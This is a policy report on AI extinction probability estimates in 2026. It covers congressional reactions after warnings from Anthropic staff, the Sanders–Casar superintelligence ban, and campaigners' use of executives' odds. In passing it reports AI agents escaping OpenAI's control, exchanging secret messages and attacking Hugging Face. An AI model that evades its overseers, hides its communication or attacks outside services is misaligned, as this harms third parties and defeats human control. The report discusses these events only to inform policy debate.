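Two Chinese specialists joined by video, and neither offered a percentage. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that Hinton wasn't exaggerating, saying that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe. He added that people could cause a catastrophe with today's AI by misunderstanding what it is. Sanders instead asked Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, about international cooperation. Xue said it had been weak partly because the risks are so uncertain. That uncertainty is also a reason to doubt precise odds.

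The American critics Pekingnology quotes objected to the guest list and did not address the odds. Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to safety was letting another country set the global standard.

European leaders have cited experts on the risk of extinction without giving odds. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. The following month, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence, but he called this an extreme and unlikely case and told people not to lose sleep over it.

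### Congress after the Anthropic warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Evan Hubinger's estimate reached Congress within hours. By 11 September, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, as saying Washington needed to "wake up", and reports that Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

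None of the lawmakers quoted in either article repeated Hubinger's number. Solender's story quotes Hubinger's line about AI killing all humans but leaves out the "more than 10%" that followed it. The figure helped make the warning famous, but members of Congress were responding to the idea that the people building AI think it could kill everyone.

Some of their proposals were new that week, but several of the most prominent were older than the warnings.

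| Proposal | Backers | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | March 2026 |
| Make developers include a "kill switch" that people can operate | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Before the warnings |
| Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | 3 September |
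| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Sanders and Greg Casar | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September |
| A special session of Congress on AI | Anna Paulina Luna | 9 September, after the warnings |
| A bipartisan select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego | After the warnings, though Lieu had also suggested one privately |

Sanders and Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), gave no probability of catastrophe. It argued from events, chiefly the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control that summer and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages.

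Sanders had already announced his bill when the warnings came out, so they can't have been his reason for it, but he presented them that way. On 9 September, the week after the announcement, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him as saying that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence". The warnings gave him a better argument for the bill and may have won it more attention.

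Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from the big AI companies was on the programme. Senators could at least ask Hinton what his 10–20% meant, but they were unlikely to hear a low estimate, whereas Schumer's forum had included people from both ends of the scale.

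Little of this could become law quickly. The House had four working days left before the November elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, was planning a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won. They won both houses, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

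### Does any law depend on a p(doom)?

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders's office released, quotes Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out" in its opening list of findings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 25 March.

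Findings explain why Congress is acting but don't require anyone to do anything. This finding is ninth in a list of ten, between Larry Ellison's prediction of constant surveillance and the size of a data centre Mark Zuckerberg is building. Most of the others concern jobs and wealth. The drafters quoted Dario Amodei on unemployment and on humanity's readiness for so much power, but did not include his 25% estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

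The construction ban would end only after Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including government review of AI products, workers' share of the profits and household electricity bills, and expressly lifted the ban. The ban would continue even if Hinton lowered his estimate to 1%. The numbers that have legal force in the draft are measures of electricity. For example, a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts may count as an AI data centre even if nobody has shown that it runs AI at scale.

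The superintelligence bill bases its ban on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping someone design a biological weapon. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

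The drafters had good reason to avoid a probability. A rule against any system with a p(doom) above 1% would leave a court to decide whether to believe Yann LeCun or Roman Yampolskiy. A court could at least look at test results to see whether a model deceives people. But the definition still requires judgement, because nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and they would probably disagree for many of the same reasons people disagree about p(doom).

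Casar complained that AI companies set their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Some industries have a numerical limit set by regulators. American aviation guidance, for example, sets the acceptable chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner at roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have failure rates for the parts, but nobody has such rates for a superintelligence.

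The European Union's AI Act comes closer to using a probability, because it defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. But to decide which general-purpose models need the strictest supervision, it uses the amount of computation used in training, which officials can calculate. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

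Estimates can still influence a bill's supporters. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that several AI company employees endorsed the ban. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. He gave no percentage, but if he meant that catastrophe was more likely than not, his p(doom) on that path is above 50%.

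### Dismissing the numbers

However, the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Someone who sincerely puts p(doom) at 60% might therefore persuade such a lawmaker less than someone who puts it at 5%. The lawmaker also backed a select committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from learning the subject.

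The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings as part of a recurring panic about data centres. A high estimate of catastrophe is a separate issue from the backlash against new data centres, but both were in the news at the same time, and treating them as one made the estimate easier to dismiss.

President Donald Trump's opinion mattered most, since he could veto any bill. On 10 September he told reporters in Texas that he had no concerns about AI leading to extinction but was worried about losing the lead over China. Four days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said he would rename it "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it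 sound fake. He also said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Sanders and Casar published their bill to ban superintelligence the next day.

Even people who accept Hubinger's estimate could take his point about China seriously. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 10% if both countries carry on, 8% if only the United States pauses, and 2% if both do. Someone who believed this might think a two-point reduction wasn't worth losing the lead, but still strongly want a joint pause. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but it would also impose the American pause without waiting for one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also wanted an enforceable deal with China, but he declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured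 approach".

Trump's tone softened in October. He announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

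Amram thinks Trump could still change his mind if enough voters wanted him to, because Trump has never been very committed to particular policies. Trump's autumn remarks fit that theory, but they don't show that he now takes extinction seriously. "Bad elements" could mean fraud, hacking or lost jobs, and someone who thought the extinction risk was zero could still want guardrails against those.

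## How do campaigners use AI executives' own odds?

Campaigners quote AI executives' warnings as admissions, arguing that if the people building AI think it could kill everyone, governments should stop them. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have both used Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate this way. ControlAI, another campaign group, relies instead on the one-sentence statement that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed in 2023, which gives no odds. No published test seems to have isolated the effect of quoting an executive's percentage. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, executives' warnings did fairly well with liberals and failed with conservatives.

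### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The executives know the technology better than almost anyone.
2. Warning about it hurts their companies, so they probably mean what they say.
3. Governments wouldn't let any other industry impose so large a risk.

Campaigners conclude that governments should restrict AI companies, or stop them from building superintelligence. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a short version of this argument in September 2026. Common Dreams quoted him asking why Congress wasn't listening to "the people building the most powerful AI systems in the world".

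A lot depends on whether warnings really hurt the companies. Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that an executive privately believes AI is very dangerous. If executives who believe this are five times as likely to say so as executives who don't, hearing a warning raises the listener's probability to 83%. But if alarm is good for business, executives who see little danger will give warnings too. With a ratio of 1.25 instead of five, the probability rises only to 56%. (All these figures are invented.)

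Another version of the argument doesn't depend on the executives being sincere. Someone who announces a 25% risk of disaster and keeps building is either endangering everyone or misleading the public, and a government might want to step in either way. *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, makes a similar argument. Evan Greer, the group's director, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but that people should believe them about the danger. These two claims are consistent only if there are other reasons to think AI is dangerous, and Greer does mention harm that the companies have already done.

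Amodei has an answer to the charge of inconsistency. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), he thinks a careful company should get to the most powerful AI first, because otherwise a more reckless one will. On this view, his 25% is the risk from the whole race, not the risk that Anthropic adds. If the total would be 27% without Anthropic (another invented figure), the company makes people slightly safer.

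This is a better answer to a campaign against Anthropic alone than to one that wants everybody to stop. In MIRI's November 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues accept that if the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. That is one reason they ask for a worldwide halt.

### Do executives know the odds?

Executives see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build next, so they are worth listening to about what AI will soon be able to do. They are less qualified to estimate the odds of catastrophe, which also depend on how governments, armies and the public respond.

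MIRI's own material weakens the appeal to expertise. On *Do not accept*, a campaign website from November 2026, MIRI complains that AI companies don't understand how their AIs work. If so, the people who run those companies can know they are taking a risk without knowing how big it is. MIRI supports the complaint by quoting Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He credited the success of certain architectures to "divine benevolence". Shazeer was joking, in a 2020 paper about variations on one component of the transformer, but he did admit that he couldn't explain why they worked.

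### Does alarm hurt the company?

In July 2026 Anthropic paid for a television commercial that raised the dangers of AI. It opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a narrator asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he had thought it was satire, according to Fortune (2026). Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it more seriously. Companies seldom buy advertisements they expect to hurt them, so Anthropic presumably thought talking about danger would win people over.

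Alarm about AI may also help the companies that build it. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the warnings were "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that big AI companies call AI dangerous to block competing open-source projects.

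But alarm can also hurt AI companies. Fortune suggested that Amodei's speaking directly about people's fears might be turning users against Anthropic. In September, Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public opinion and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the idea of extinction, though they should have wanted to raise the alarm too if doing so were reliably profitable.

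David Krueger, the researcher who later spoke on Bernie Sanders's panel, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction a corporate stunt, because the fear is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its age shows that the companies didn't invent the idea, but doesn't explain why a particular executive repeats it. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Krueger conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, but he thought they were mainly desperate for somebody to defuse a race towards something that scares them.

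The effect probably depends on the audience. Investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", while voters hear a reason to shut the company down. A percentage is also harder for a company to use in a commercial than a thoughtful question, so Amodei's 25% is more useful to a campaigner looking for a damaging admission than his general remarks about risk.

### Would another industry be allowed to do this?

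Scher and colleagues write that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They point out that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Ng draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He says that oil companies spent years making people afraid of it, and that the resulting shortage of nuclear plants led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. His example shows that excessive caution can kill people too, but not that caution about AI is excessive, because a reactor accident can't end humanity. Anyone who wants to halt AI should still count what people would lose, and Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan.

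Campaigners could make the comparison with other industries without citing an executive's number. If regulators require precautions against risks 300 times smaller than 10%, their threshold is about 0.03%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried people surveyed, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, more than ten times that threshold. Citing Amodei adds little to the logic, though a warning from an AI company's own CEO is easier to remember.

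### What the campaigns say

PauseAI uses executives' odds most directly. Its list of p(doom) values, which journalists also copy, places Amodei directly above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and Elon Musk a little below it. At the bottom is an appeal to join the group "however high your p(doom) is". The entry for PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives his p(doom) as 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his estimate already assumes that campaigns like his have a good chance of success.

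ControlAI opens *Superintelligent AI* with a warning from "top experts" and asks visitors to contact their representatives. In *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, it argues that concern about extinction isn't niche because "even the AI CEOs" share it, and lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei under the 2023 statement.

MIRI quotes executives on the odds of catastrophe, although a footnote on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses "concerns with the practice of trying to assign a 'p(doom)'". MIRI's *Do not accept* campaign takes the form of terms and conditions that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a LessWrong post, MIRI also planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

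The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, mostly leaves executives' odds out of its campaigns. In an October 2025 statement, it asked for a ban on superintelligence. In February 2026 it launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). When it announced its election-year advertising, its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, talked about jobs, intimacy and young minds but didn't mention extinction.

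| Campaigner | Date and medium | Exact words | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Website, online in 2026 | "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future" | Join PauseAI to stop them |
| ControlAI | Website, August 2026 | "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" | Prohibit superintelligence |
| MIRI | Treaty proposal, November 2025 | "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" | A verified worldwide halt |
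| MIRI | Website and film, November 2026 | "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone" | Sign to reject the companies' terms |
| Future of Life Institute | Open statement, October 2025 | "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Future of Life Institute | Announcement of advertisements for the 2026 election debate | "AI is already erasing human jobs" | "Common-sense safety standards" |

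### Checking the quotations

The quotations in MIRI's treaty proposal are mostly accurate. Scher and colleagues cut the words "around, like" from Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate, which makes him sound a little more definite. They quote Amodei's 10–25% accurately but don't mention that his estimate also covered misuse and conflict.

That omission matters because Scher and colleagues say that humanity could probably survive such dangers. They want a halt mainly because of misaligned AI, which is only part of what Amodei was estimating. The next section of their proposal begins by calling a "10% chance of extinction" unacceptable. They take the 10% from surveys of experts, but a reader who has just seen Amodei's range could easily think it came from him. CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* makes this mistake, giving Amodei's estimate as "a 10-25% chance of extinction".

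The proposal also includes an undated quote from Altman, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote this on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, and added that some other threats were more certain to happen. Musk's line about a "fundamental risk" to civilization is from 2017, six years before he founded xAI. Both men may still believe what they said, but neither was speaking against the interests of the AI company he now runs.

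The phrase "on par with nuclear war" in ControlAI's headline changes the meaning of the 2023 statement and goes further than its signatories did. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That is a claim about what governments should work on, and someone could have signed it while thinking that nuclear war was ten times more likely to end humanity.

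MIRI goes further still with the words "very likely kill everyone" in a heading. The first evidence under it is the same 2023 statement, which was signed by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei but gives no likelihood. Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, and Altman calls the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low". MIRI's staff do think extinction is very likely if anybody builds superintelligence, but a visitor could reasonably conclude that the three executives agree with them.

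### Does it persuade anyone?

The most direct evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

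For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping from a test and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but it had also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. It gives no sample sizes and doesn't say whether the first script included any percentages. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who don't trust the executives.

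Participants in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, supported all six policies Engagious described, including safety tests and a "kill switch". Campaigners may not need to cite anyone's p(doom) to win support for measures like these, but a ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran a larger test for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

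This method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have persuaded people and still come last. The test also came before the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff, and it didn't isolate the effect of executives' odds. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the 2023 statement came out, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. The executives' signatures got attention, but they don't seem to have led many people to look up what governments could do.

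On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reports a pilot with more encouraging results. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants may have said this partly to please whoever wrote the material, and the pilot didn't test whether executives' odds had any effect.

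ControlAI says that more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign, and that it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. It partly credits thousands of messages from constituents. These totals don't show whether the executives' names helped.

Ng disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but he respects them. He objects to organisations testing messages on the public to find whatever turns people against AI. By that standard, a campaigner who believes in the danger and quotes Amodei behaves better than one who switches to talking about data centres because that message polls well.

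### Does quoting executives teach them to keep quiet?

Safety advocates have a reason to worry about the tactic, because it penalizes executives for being honest. PauseAI listed the numbers Amodei and Musk gave next to Russian roulette, while Altman, who never gave a number, isn't on the list. Any lawyer advising a chief executive could see the advantage of following Altman's example. If the others stopped answering, the public would know less about what they believe, and campaigners would lose some of their best material.

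There is little evidence that campaigners' use of executives' odds has led the executives to withhold or lower them. Amodei gave his 25% in September 2025, two years after his earlier figures began to circulate. Altman has moved from "the greatest threat" in 2015 to "very low" in 2026, but he may have done so to help sell shares in his company, or because he changed his mind.

In a reply that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in August, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but didn't think that he or other leaders had caused most of it by warning about the risks. He blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades, and doubted that a glitzy marketing campaign would help. If he is right, he would gain little by saying less about the risks. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries,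 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did, which is consistent with his explanation.

Campaigners use executives who avoid numbers too. ControlAI and MIRI both cite Altman's and Hassabis's signatures on a statement that gives no odds. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* criticizes the signatories for now seeming baffled that people believed a statement they signed voluntarily. That criticism is fair, but voluntary statements are also the easiest for executives to stop making.

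Krueger told the Canadian committee that the executives' openness about the risks was "commendable", which campaigners seldom say when they quote executives. Campaigners could also make it less comfortable for executives to withhold their odds. If PauseAI added Altman and Hassabis to its list with the words "declined to answer", refusing would no longer keep them off it.
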